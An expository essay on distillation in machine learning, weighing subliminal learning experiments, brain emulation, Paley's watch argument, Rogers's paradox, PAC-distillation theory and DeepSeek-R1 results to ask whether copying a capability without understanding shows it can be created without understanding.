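Under some conditions, a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student on the rest. The training data doesn't include the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names the cat far more often than it did before training.

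Cloud and colleagues also devised a version with handwritten digits, which is easier to analyze. The network has one output for each of the ten digits, plus a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls "ghost" outputs. The teacher is trained to recognize digits using only the ten digit outputs. The spare outputs change only because they share internal layers with the digit outputs. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher is then trained to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of pure noise. Its training uses no images of digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

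In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times with three spare outputs. The students averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, where guessing would give about 10%.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The explanation comes from a single step of gradient descent. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount δ. For any input, the teacher's outputs then change by approximately Jδ, where J is a table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student still has the original weights. If it trains on the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

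student's step = η Jᵀ(Jδ)

Here η is the step size, and Jᵀ is the same table of slopes with its rows and columns swapped, which converts differences in the outputs into changes in the weights. Multiplying this step by δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

δ · (student's step) = η |Jδ|²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student's step has a component in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's outputs have changed, regardless of the input or what the outputs are about. If δ came from a gradient step that made the teacher better at recognizing digits, the student's small step makes the student better at it too.

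The argument works because the same J applies to both networks. In a simple example, a shared weight of 1 multiplies the input, the task output multiplies the result by 3, and a spare output multiplies it by 2. An input of 1 therefore gives outputs of 3 and 2. If training raises the teacher's shared weight to 1.2, its outputs become 3.6 and 2.4. A student with the original weights now has to raise its spare output from 2 to 2.4. It can do so by raising the shared weight, which also raises its task output. If the student's spare output instead multiplies by −2, it has to get from −2 to 2.4. Gradient descent then lowers the shared weight, which also lowers the task output, moving it away from the teacher's. The effect of the teacher's spare output therefore depends on the weights the student already has.

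*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof applies near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher. Kitkana and Arora checked this in the digit experiment. About 78% of the student's steps pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average alignment was 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed the part of each step that lay in this direction, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This small part of each step was therefore responsible for the student's skill with digits.

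### How much do the two models have to share?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, because otherwise the student cannot trace the pattern in the numbers back to the same trait. This now looks too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used sets of small language models that differ in known ways. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any comparable student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. These are their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters:

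| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last row is well above chance, so a shared start is not necessary, though it makes the effect much larger in these models. In a second family, OLMo, using the same model as teacher and student again worked best, but sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing only the training data. Larger models from different companies show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers,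 depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

The effect can depend heavily on the system prompt (standing instruction). Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In one setting, the student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without it.

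They also found the effect only when they used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no effect in three models when all the weights were trained. But Tang and her colleagues got transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, so LoRA isn't always required. Nobody has yet explained why the larger models behaved differently.

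Some of the signal is visible in how often the biased teacher's lists begin with each number. Tang and her colleagues counted these frequencies, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The artificial lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An engineer could read the frequencies without knowing that they favored an animal, because the connection between those numbers and cats lies in the weights the two models share.

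This also explains an apparent conflict with Stanton and his colleagues, who found that students agreed with their teacher about 77% of the time whether or not they were given the teacher's starting weights. A shared start matters most when the teacher's outputs don't show what is being passed on. Their students learned from the teacher's answers to the task they had to perform, and such answers are informative whatever weights the student starts with.

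### Which claim survives

The copy still works without anyone reading the encoding. Even subliminal learning, which depends heavily on what the two networks share internally, doesn't require anyone to understand what they share. The engineers only have to start both networks from the same weights.

The evidence supports the claim that distillation does not have to transfer the teacher's encoding. A student that starts from random weights builds its own encoding, and the work on unlearning suggests that much of what the teacher does not show in its outputs is lost. But when the two networks start from the same weights, training on outputs can push the student's weights in the direction the teacher's have already moved, so it is too strong to say that the encoding is never transferred.

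A defender of the argument from distillation can accept this by weakening A2. A2 is the premise that nothing about the teacher's encoding goes into the student's training, which is doubtful when the student starts from the teacher's original weights. The weaker premise that no *understanding* of the encoding goes in is enough for the argument, and it is true of both the cat-loving student and the voice-search student.

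## Does copying a thing without understanding it show anything about making it?

In the argument from distillation, A4 is the premise that leads from copying a capability without understanding it to creating one without understanding it. People copy many other things without understanding them, and those cases can help test A4.

### Duplicating a file

The weights of a trained network are numbers in a file, which anyone can copy with a single command. The computer reads each number and writes it somewhere else, and the copy has exactly the same capability as the original. The person who types the command doesn't have to know what the numbers do, or even that they belong to a neural network.

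Nobody infers from this how the weights came about. The same command would duplicate a calculator program whose author understood every line, or a file of random noise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the maker of a file understood its contents. The command works if the maker did, and it works just as well if the maker didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a successful copy is

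(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.3

so the copy is no evidence either way.

Yet file copying satisfies the premises of the argument from distillation, if A2 claims only that no understanding of the encoding goes into the student. Replacing a network's random weights with the duplicated ones gives the network a capability it lacked (A1). No understanding of the encoding went into the process (the weaker A2), no engineer has any (A3), and giving a capability to a system that lacked it counts as creating one (A4), so A5 follows. But if a copy command is enough to prove A5, A5 is a much weaker claim than it appeared to be.

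### A copied function and a new encoding

A defender of the argument can answer that distillation does more than copy a file. Copying a file reproduces the encoding, and with it the function (the mapping from inputs to outputs). Distillation from random weights reproduces only the function, more or less closely, and creates a new encoding for it.

A student trained from random weights shows that a working encoding need not be written by a person who understood it, or copied from an encoding that was. The student's encoding is not a copy, and its engineers could not have written it. A second copy of a file does not show this, because someone who understood the original may have written it.

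The people in Yudkowsky's parable, who can add without knowing how, could use the same method by working out many sums and training a network on their answers. If the training went well, they would have a calculator whose encoding nobody designed, and they would still have no insight into arithmetic. But they would not have created the ability to add, since they already had it.

Even with this difference, only part of the argument holds, because the engineers still need good outputs before they start. If they already have a system that does a job, they can produce another encoding for the same job without understanding either one. Distillation alone doesn't show that they could produce one without the first system.

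### Porting a program and emulating a brain

The idea of copying a capability without understanding it is older than distillation. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) applied it to the human brain in *If Uploads Come First*. Programmers can port software (move it to a new kind of computer) without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it was written in. Hanson later explained the idea to Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, with the example of an emulator, a program that lets a new computer run software written for an old one. Whoever writes the emulator has to know what each instruction of the old computer does, but not whether a particular program uses those instructions to play chess or calculate wages.

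For a brain, the equivalent of the language would be the behavior of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Hanson supposed that scientists would learn how each kind of unit changes its state as it interacts with others. They would then take a brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each unit were good enough, the computer would respond to inputs as the original brain did, even though nobody understood how the brain was organized at any higher level.

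Hanson proposed copying a human mind into a computer as a way to get human-level intelligence if designing it from scratch turned out to be too hard. His scenario therefore depends on the possibility that people could copy a mind without being able to design one. In that case, a successful copy would not show that they could have made the original.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, doubts that the port would work in practice. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he writes that he would like to believe in it, because people would find it hard to turn an emulation they didn't understand into something more dangerous. He agrees with Hanson's side that the first step is to map the connections in a human brain, but he thinks scientists would then have to reverse-engineer the brain by working out what its parts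 do and how.

One of Byrnes's examples is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronized pulses every few minutes while a mother is nursing. The pulses can be described in one sentence, but researchers took decades to reproduce them from the properties of the individual neurons, even though they knew what result they were looking for. They found that the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. Byrnes also mentions the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. As far as he knew in 2023, nobody had reproduced all of its behavior from a model of those neurons, though he said he was not familiar with the details.

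In Hanson's terms, Byrnes argues that the brain's language is much harder to learn than it looks. Animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours after they ate it, and this seems to depend on molecular changes that last for three to eight hours. A scientist who recorded each neuron for a few seconds would miss these changes. Byrnes suspects that the brain may have about as many kinds of low-level component as it has functional circuits, so skipping the reverse-engineering might save no work. If the finished model didn't work properly, a scientist who didn't know what the parts were for would have little idea which missing detail was responsible.

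These are reasons to expect the port to be difficult, but they don't prove it impossible. They apply to copying a brain's structure unit by unit, and distillation avoids some of them because it copies behavior. Engineers don't need to know the teacher's language, and gradient descent corrects the student's wrong outputs without anyone having to find the cause. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed using this method to copy a mouse. Cameras and sensors would record what the animal perceives and does, and a network would learn to control a simulated mouse in the same way. The commenter thought this wouldn't strictly require neuroscience, although neuroscience would help in choosing the network's architecture. The proposal had no experiment behind it.

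The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the copier has to know | What carries over | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicating a file | How to run the command | The encoding, and the function with it | Only the second copy |
| Porting or emulation | What each instruction or unit does | The arrangement of the instructions or units | The machine that runs them |
| Distillation from random weights | How to train a network and obtain the teacher's outputs | The function, approximately | The encoding |

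The copier needs an original in every row of the table. How much the copier has to understand depends on the copying method, so it is a poor guide to how much the original's maker had to understand.

### A watch that makes watches

The reply from the teacher resembles an older argument about design. In *Natural Theology* (1802), William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. Its parts fit together for a purpose, and Paley inferred that it must have had a maker. He then supposed the finder discovers that the watch, as it runs, produces another watch like itself, using a mould or a set of lathes and files inside it. The watch on the heath may have come from an earlier watch, so perhaps no watchmaker is needed.

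Paley thought that the earlier watch would account for the existence of the new watch but not for the way its parts serve a purpose, because the earlier watch had the same well-fitted parts. He compared the earlier watch to a stream that drives a mill. One might loosely say that the stream grinds the corn, but nobody would say that it built the mill. He thought an endless series of earlier watches wouldn't help either, just as adding links to a chain, even infinitely many, brings it no closer to holding itself up.

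The same reasoning applies to a chain of distilled networks. A student's ability to recognize speech comes from its teacher, whose ability may come from an earlier teacher. Each step explains how one network got the ability, but not how any network came to have it in the first place. This supports the reply that appeals to the teacher.

Paley went further, concluding that the watch's original maker was an artificer "who understood its mechanism, and designed its use". His story of the self-copying watch shows only that copying doesn't explain where the design came from. To conclude that the maker understood the watch, he relied on a separate principle, that there can be no design without a designer. Natural selection is the best-known reason to doubt that principle. Anyone who used Paley's conclusion against A5 would be assuming what A5 denies. The reply from the teacher doesn't assume this,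 because according to R3, optimization produced the first teacher.

Distillation also differs from Paley's watch in a way that weakens his principle a little. The watch contains tools set up to make the particular parts of the new watch, which are the same as its own. A student trained from random weights ends up with weights that serve a purpose, though nobody who understood them arranged them. Paley could answer that the purpose came from the teacher's outputs and that the engineers arranged the training, as a builder arranges a mill. But a builder knows how the millstones grind corn, whereas the engineers don't know how the student's weights recognize speech.

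Paley also warned against drawing conclusions from the finder's ignorance. Hardly anyone knows how craftsmen turn oval frames, he observed, but that is no reason to doubt that the craftsmen exist or have the skill. Likewise, if engineers can't explain a network they have distilled, that alone doesn't show that the people who made the teacher couldn't explain it. A3 claims that they couldn't, but the evidence for A3 comes from what researchers know about training and interpreting networks, not from how easy networks are to copy.

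### When everyone copies

A single copier can do well in a population where others find things out for themselves. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Alan Rogers (1988) used a simple model to study what happens when copying spreads. He invented a species, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn individually by investigating the environment, which somewhat reduces their fitness. Others learn socially by copying a member of the previous generation.

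Suppose, for example, that the right behavior earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. Learning individually uses 4 points, and copying uses none. A learner always finds the right behavior, so it earns 10 − 4 = 6. Each generation has a 20% chance of an upheaval, after which an old behavior is right half the time and so earns 0 on average.

Let p be the share of copiers in the population and V the average payoff of a copier. With probability 1 − p, a copier imitates a learner, whose behavior was worth 10 in the last generation. With probability p, it imitates another copier, whose behavior was worth V. Either way, the behavior keeps its value only if there has been no upheaval, so

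V = 0.8 × [(1 − p) × 10 + p × V]

which gives V = 8(1 − p)/(1 − 0.8p). The results are:

| Share of copiers | Payoff to a learner | Payoff to a copier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 6 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 62.5% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| All | – | 0 | 0 |

A lone copier does better than the learners because it gets nearly fresh information without the effort of learning. A moderate number of copiers even raises the population's average score. But copiers leave more offspring as long as they outscore learners, so their share grows until it reaches 62.5%. At that point both strategies score 6, the same as in a population with no copiers. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment, and after it had changed enough times, their behavior would be no better than a guess. Researchers call the result Rogers's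 paradox, because copying saves effort and spreads, yet leaves the population no better off.

A copier and a distilled student both benefit from something that others found out. One copier's success therefore doesn't show that a population could do without learners, and a distilled student's success similarly doesn't show that engineers could do without teachers. The model supports R1, the premise that distillation needs a capable teacher.

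Rogers's model doesn't show whether the learners have to understand anything. In his example, rats try unfamiliar foods and avoid any that make them ill, which they can do without knowing how poison works. Copying also fails in the model partly because the environment changes. If upheavals never happened, a copier would earn 10 as long as copiers made up less than 100% of the population, and a single discovery could serve every later generation. An old teacher of arithmetic stays accurate because the rules of addition don't change, but a teacher of current slang goes out of date. The model also assumes that copiers make no mistakes, so it leaves out any loss of quality from repeated copying.

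A more recent version of the model, in Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky's *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), adds an AI system that copies the whole population. Members of the simulated population could learn from the world, from each other or from the AI, and learning from the AI carried no penalty. In the long run, the population did no better than one in which everyone learned individually. The researchers stress that their AI system is highly simplified: at the end of each round, its chance of giving the right behavior is the share of the population that has it. Within those limits, copying through an AI system did not remove the need for some members to learn from the world directly.

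### When copying raises the average

Human culture does seem to make people more successful, so Rogers asked which of his assumptions might be wrong. He noted that in his model, nobody improves a behavior after copying it or decides whether to copy based on how good the available information is. *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, a later study of the same kind of model, describes the general condition: copying raises a population's average success only if it makes individual learning more accurate or less burdensome. One way to do this is to copy first and switch to individual learning if the result is unsatisfactory.

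Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, analyzed a population of this mixed kind. Their imitators watch members of the previous generation and pick up a useful skill if anyone they watch has it. If nobody does, they try to learn it themselves. When a skilled individual is available, the advantage of imitating is

D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S

where D is the value of the skill, δ is the chance of acquiring it alone, C_I is the cost of individual learning and C_S is the cost of imitating. The first term is the benefit of being more likely to get the skill, and the remaining terms are the saving in cost.

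Suppose a skill is worth 10. Individual learning succeeds 80% of the time and reduces the learner's payoff by 2, while imitation doesn't reduce it. An individual learner then gets 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 on average, as in the earlier example. Imitating a skilled individual yields 10, which is 4 more: 2 from greater reliability and 2 from avoiding the reduction. Now suppose that each imitator watches only one individual and the world changes in 20% of generations. If everyone else learns individually, the probability that the individual learned the skill and that it is still useful is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Otherwise, the imitator learns alone and gets 6 on average. The imitator's overall average is therefore 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 6 = 8.56. If having the ability to imitate reduces this by a fixed 1, the imitator still averages 7.56, compared with 6 for an individual learner.

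In Boyd and Richerson's model, if these imitators have an advantage in a population of individual learners, they keep it however common they become, unlike Rogers's copiers. A population made up entirely of imitators therefore scores more than 6 on average. When the world changes, the imitators learn the new skill themselves, so copying never replaces individual learning.

Boyd and Richerson also describe how copying can contribute to skills that nobody could have invented alone. Suppose an early human finds a better way to strike flakes from a stone. If everyone has to work out stoneworking alone, the improvement is lost when its inventor dies. If others can learn it by watching, the next generation starts with the better technique and may improve it again. Copying preserves each improvement, but the improvements come from individuals changing what they copied.

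### Where the inference holds

Whether copying without understanding shows anything about creating depends on which of the three meanings of "creating" is used. If creating a capability means giving it to a system that lacked it, the inference is valid, because every successful copy is a creation and a copier who understood nothing has still made one. But duplicating a file also counts as creating in this sense, so almost nobody would dispute the conclusion. Even Yudkowsky's calculator makers could duplicate a working calculator if somebody handed them one.

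If creating a capability means bringing it into the world for the first time, copying one without understanding it doesn't show that one can be created without understanding. For example, people can copy a calculator program without knowing how it works, even if its author understood every line. Their copying doesn't show that anyone could have written the program without understanding it. Distillation shows more than file copying does, because the student model may encode the capability in a new way. This supports the conclusion that engineers can create a new encoding without understanding it, but the teacher model already had the capability itself.

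If creating a capability means going beyond every existing system, distillation again fails to show that a capability can be created without understanding it, because a perfect copy is only as good as its original. A student might surpass its teacher, and that would be evidence of creation in this sense, but the evidence would come from the part of its performance that it did not copy.

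## What does the student get from the teacher that it could not get alone?

The reply that appeals to the teacher depends on the idea that most of the work of creating a capability goes into the teacher. Researchers can test this by training the same student with and without a teacher, then comparing the results and the data, computing time and money used in each case. If the student does about as well alone, the teacher only saved some effort, but if it does much worse, the teacher supplied something that the student's own training could not.

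### Copying with the original in hand

Learning theory has an exact version of this comparison. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner receives some inputs with their correct labels and has to find a rule that labels nearly all new inputs correctly. It doesn't know the true rule or how common each input is. Boix-Adserà defines PAC-distillation by also giving the learner the complete source model that produces the labels. The learner has to find a model of another type, such as a smaller one, whose outputs rarely differ from the source's.

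| | PAC-learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner has | Example inputs and their labels | Example inputs and the whole source model, including its weights |
| What it doesn't know | The true rule, and how common each input is | How common each input is |
| What it has to find | A model that rarely disagrees with the rule | A model that rarely disagrees with the source |

Two numbers describe how good the result has to be. The largest share of inputs on which the new model may disagree with the source is ε, and the largest acceptable chance of missing that target is δ. Boix-Adserà calls distillation "perfect" when, given enough example inputs, the new type of model can match every possible source as closely as one likes. For that case he proves that the learner needs only

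O(log(1/δ)/ε)

example inputs, which means at most some constant times log(1/δ)/ε.

Take the constant to be 1, and allow 1% disagreement and a 5% chance of failure. The distiller then needs ln(20)/0.01, or about 300 example inputs. An ordinary learner that has to choose among N possible rules has a textbook guarantee if it gets

(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε

labeled examples. If it takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices to specify a rule, N is 2 to the power of 1,000, and the guarantee requires about 69,600 examples. The term ln N covers the danger of luck, because with so many wrong rules, one of them may fit a small set of examples by chance. An ordinary learner may get by with fewer in practice. But the bound for distillation doesn't grow with the number of possible models at all, and it holds even for types of model that nobody could learn from labeled examples.

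In this setting, the reply from the teacher is right about where the work is done, because anyone who has the source model already has most of the information that an ordinary learner must gather from examples. However, two limits make the result a poor description of ordinary distillation.

Boix-Adserà's definition of distillation gives the learner access to the teacher's weights. A student that receives only the teacher's labels is, by Boix-Adserà's definitions, an ordinary PAC-learner, so the figure of 300 doesn't apply to it. It still has advantages over a learner with a fixed set of labeled examples, since the teacher can label as many inputs as the engineers can afford, and soft targets or written reasoning give more information about each one.

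The other limit is that the bound covers only the number of examples, not computing time. Three hundred inputs may be enough to identify a good copy, but finding it could still take too long to be practical. Boix-Adserà notes that his theorem provides no efficient algorithm. Stanton and his colleagues ran into a version of this problem in practice when gradient descent failed to find a faithful copy that they knew existed. And if the new type of model can't match the source perfectly, even the bound on examples no longer holds. The learner may then need a great many examples, and in some settings no finite number is enough.

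### A case where knowing the encoding helps

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. Boix-Adserà's method extracts one efficiently from a teacher network, but only because he assumes something about the teacher's encoding. The teacher must in effect have learned such a tree.

His assumption is the linear representation property. Suppose one path through the tree asks whether it is raining and then whether it is cold. The network has the property if some weighted sum of its internal activity equals 1 when both answers are yes and 0 otherwise, and if the same is true of every other path that starts at the top of the tree. In symbols,

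w · φ(x) = g(x)

where φ(x) lists the network's internal activity for input x, g(x) is 1 if x follows the path and 0 if it doesn't, and w holds the weights of the sum. The weights may not be too large.

Let d be the number of yes-or-no features in each input and s the size of the tree. If every combination of features is equally likely, Boix-Adserà's algorithm recovers the tree in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of d, s and the other quantities involved. The best earlier algorithm, which could query the network but did not use its internals, took roughly d² · s^O(log log s) time. The best guarantee for learning a tree from random labeled examples is d^O(log s). For 100 features and a tree of size 1,024, these last two formulas give about 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰ steps, with the hidden constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2. Both formulas also have exponents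 that rise as the tree grows, unlike the bound for Boix-Adserà's algorithm.

When some combinations of features are more likely than others, the algorithm's running time also depends on 2 to the power of the tree's depth, so the guarantee is useful mainly for shallow trees. He tested the algorithm on networks he had trained to learn decision trees, and it recovered the trees.

The engineer only has to know that weighted sums corresponding to the paths exist, and does not have to specify which sum belongs to which path. That general fact about the encoding replaces a very long search. This is consistent with the argument from distillation, which is that understanding is unnecessary, not that it is useless. But the theorem shows that even a little understanding can greatly reduce the computation needed for copying.

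### Who pays for the teacher

Whether distillation saves money overall depends on how many students share a teacher. If the teacher costs 100, a student trained from scratch costs 12, and a distilled student costs 2, then n students cost 12n without a teacher and 100 + 2n with one.

| Number of students | From scratch | Distilled, including the teacher | Distilled, if the teacher already exists |
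|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 102 | 2 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| 50 | 600 | 200 | 100 |

The two routes cost the same at ten students, and distillation is cheaper only with more than ten. If someone else has already paid for the teacher, or the company needs it anyway for its own customers, distillation is cheaper from the first student.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) studies the same trade-off, predicting a student's performance from the computing budget and how engineers divide it between teacher and student. When a teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain budget, which is higher for larger students. When engineers would have to train a teacher for just one student, training the student directly generally works better.

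This finding supports the reply's claim about cost but weakens its claim that the teacher is necessary. Distillation looks cheap largely because someone else paid to train the teacher. But if ordinary training catches up with a large enough budget, a student can sometimes reach the same level alone, and the teacher only makes getting there cheaper.

The most advanced developers have no better model to copy, so they can't use distillation as a shortcut. An article in the Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It describes reinforcement learning as less efficient than distillation, because the model has to experiment to find solutions instead of imitating them.

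### The same small model, trained both ways

The break-even sum assumes that a student trained from scratch ends up as good as a distilled one. DeepSeek tested this assumption for mathematical reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek then took two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller base model that had been trained only to predict text. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning and the other on R1's responses.

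*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists the scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and MATH-500, which has 500 easier ones.

| Model | Starting point | Main training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 95.9% |
| R1, the teacher | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning in combination with other training | 79.8% | 97.3% |
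| Small model without a teacher | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| Small model with a teacher | Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |

On AIME, the small model scored 25.6 points higher when it was trained on the teacher's outputs than when it was trained with reinforcement learning itself, a difference of nearly eight problems out of 30. On the easier test, the difference was less than three points. Reinforcement learning brought the large base model to 71.0% on AIME but the small one only to 47.0%.

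This comparison is the best single piece of evidence that the teacher can supply what the student couldn't easily get alone. But it covers only one small base model and one way of doing reinforcement learning, and it leaves out the computation that went into R1. *DeepSeek-R1* draws a conclusion close to the reply from the teacher. It calls distillation economical and effective, but suggests that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

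Smaller students have made gains of similar size. According to the Hindustan Times article, a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The article attributes these figures to a study in the July 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, but doesn't name the study or the test.

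The gain depends heavily on the test. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.77% over eight mathematics contests, while the student that DeepSeek made from it averaged 33.74%. These scores measure how often attempts succeed on average, and a base model may be able to solve a problem that it usually gets wrong. The low score therefore does not show that the base model had almost no mathematical ability or that the teacher provided nearly all of the student's.

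### Counting success over many attempts

To find out what a model can solve at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. They call the result pass@k, which is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. One model can have higher accuracy than another but lower pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example of two hypothetical models and three questions.

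| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving question 1 in one attempt | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of solving question 2 in one attempt | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of solving question 3 in one attempt | 0.3% | 50% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 60.1% | 50% |
| Average with 2 attempts | 66.2% | 75% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 84.5% | 100% |

Model A is better for a user who wants one answer. Model B can solve all three questions and is only unreliable.

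Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. During training, a program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if wrong. The comparison used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models were well ahead with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

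The researchers also checked whether the trained models' solutions were new by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. For two AIME problems, responses from the version trained with reinforcement learning had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could easily have produced them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Two problems are weak evidence for so general a claim, but the pass@k results don't depend on them.

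Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, the student that DeepSeek distilled using Qwen2.5-Math-7B as its base outscored that base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues inferred that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns, while reinforcement learning leaves it within the limits of its base model.

A high pass@k can partly reflect lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer on about 23% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one response contained correct reasoning all the way to the answer.

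Even so, a capability has to be reliable, and pass@k at a high k doesn't measure reliability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts isn't reliable, although its pass@256 on that problem is 92%. Training that raises the rate from 1% to 90% gives the model a capability it lacked, even if it could already have produced every correct solution. Kim and her colleagues use "capability" for pass@k itself, so their statement that reinforcement learning doesn't improve capability means only that it doesn't increase the range of problems a model can occasionally solve, which is better called the model's reach.

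### Reasoning patterns, knowledge or flexibility

If distillation extends what a student can do, something in the teacher's text must be responsible. Kim and colleagues objected that Yue and colleagues' student had trained on up to 800,000 of R1's responses, which probably contained both better ways of reasoning and mathematics that the base model had never learned. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two.

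Kim and colleagues tried to separate learning to reason from learning new mathematics, using a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They let it attempt 7,500 training questions 256 times each and threw out the questions it never got right. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, then wrote solutions to the remaining questions, and the researchers trained the small model on up to four correct solutions to each. They argued that these solutions would teach the model how to reason but no new mathematics, because it had already solved every question at least once.

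This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up when given many attempts, as base models had with versions trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's student, made from the same base model, stayed ahead. On AIME 2025 it reached 70.0% with 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did not improve with 512. Kim and her colleagues concluded that distillation expands what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

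The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 70.0% and 56.7% is four problems. The two students also differed in more than knowledge, since one trained on at most 30,000 solutions by QwQ-32B and the other on up to 800,000 responses by R1. The researchers' filter also removed the hardest questions, so their student missed practice on hard problems as well as any new facts. The experiment does show that a teacher's style of reasoning on familiar problems isn't enough, at least for a model of this size.

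Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, give more credit to style. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 write one response to each, of which 85.4% were correct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on all 920 examples, including the ones R1 got wrong, and compared it with three models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems each.

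| Test | Base model | Best of the three trained by reinforcement learning | Distilled on 920 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2024, eight attempts | 46.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT February 2025, one attempt | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions), one attempt | 34.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 70.1% | 90.7% | 93.8% |

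The researchers acknowledge that the number of examples makes the contrast look greater than it is. Each response by R1 contains a whole attempt at a solution, while a model in reinforcement learning gets only a signal of whether each of its own attempts was right. The 920 responses also depend on the teacher's training, which the number of examples doesn't count.

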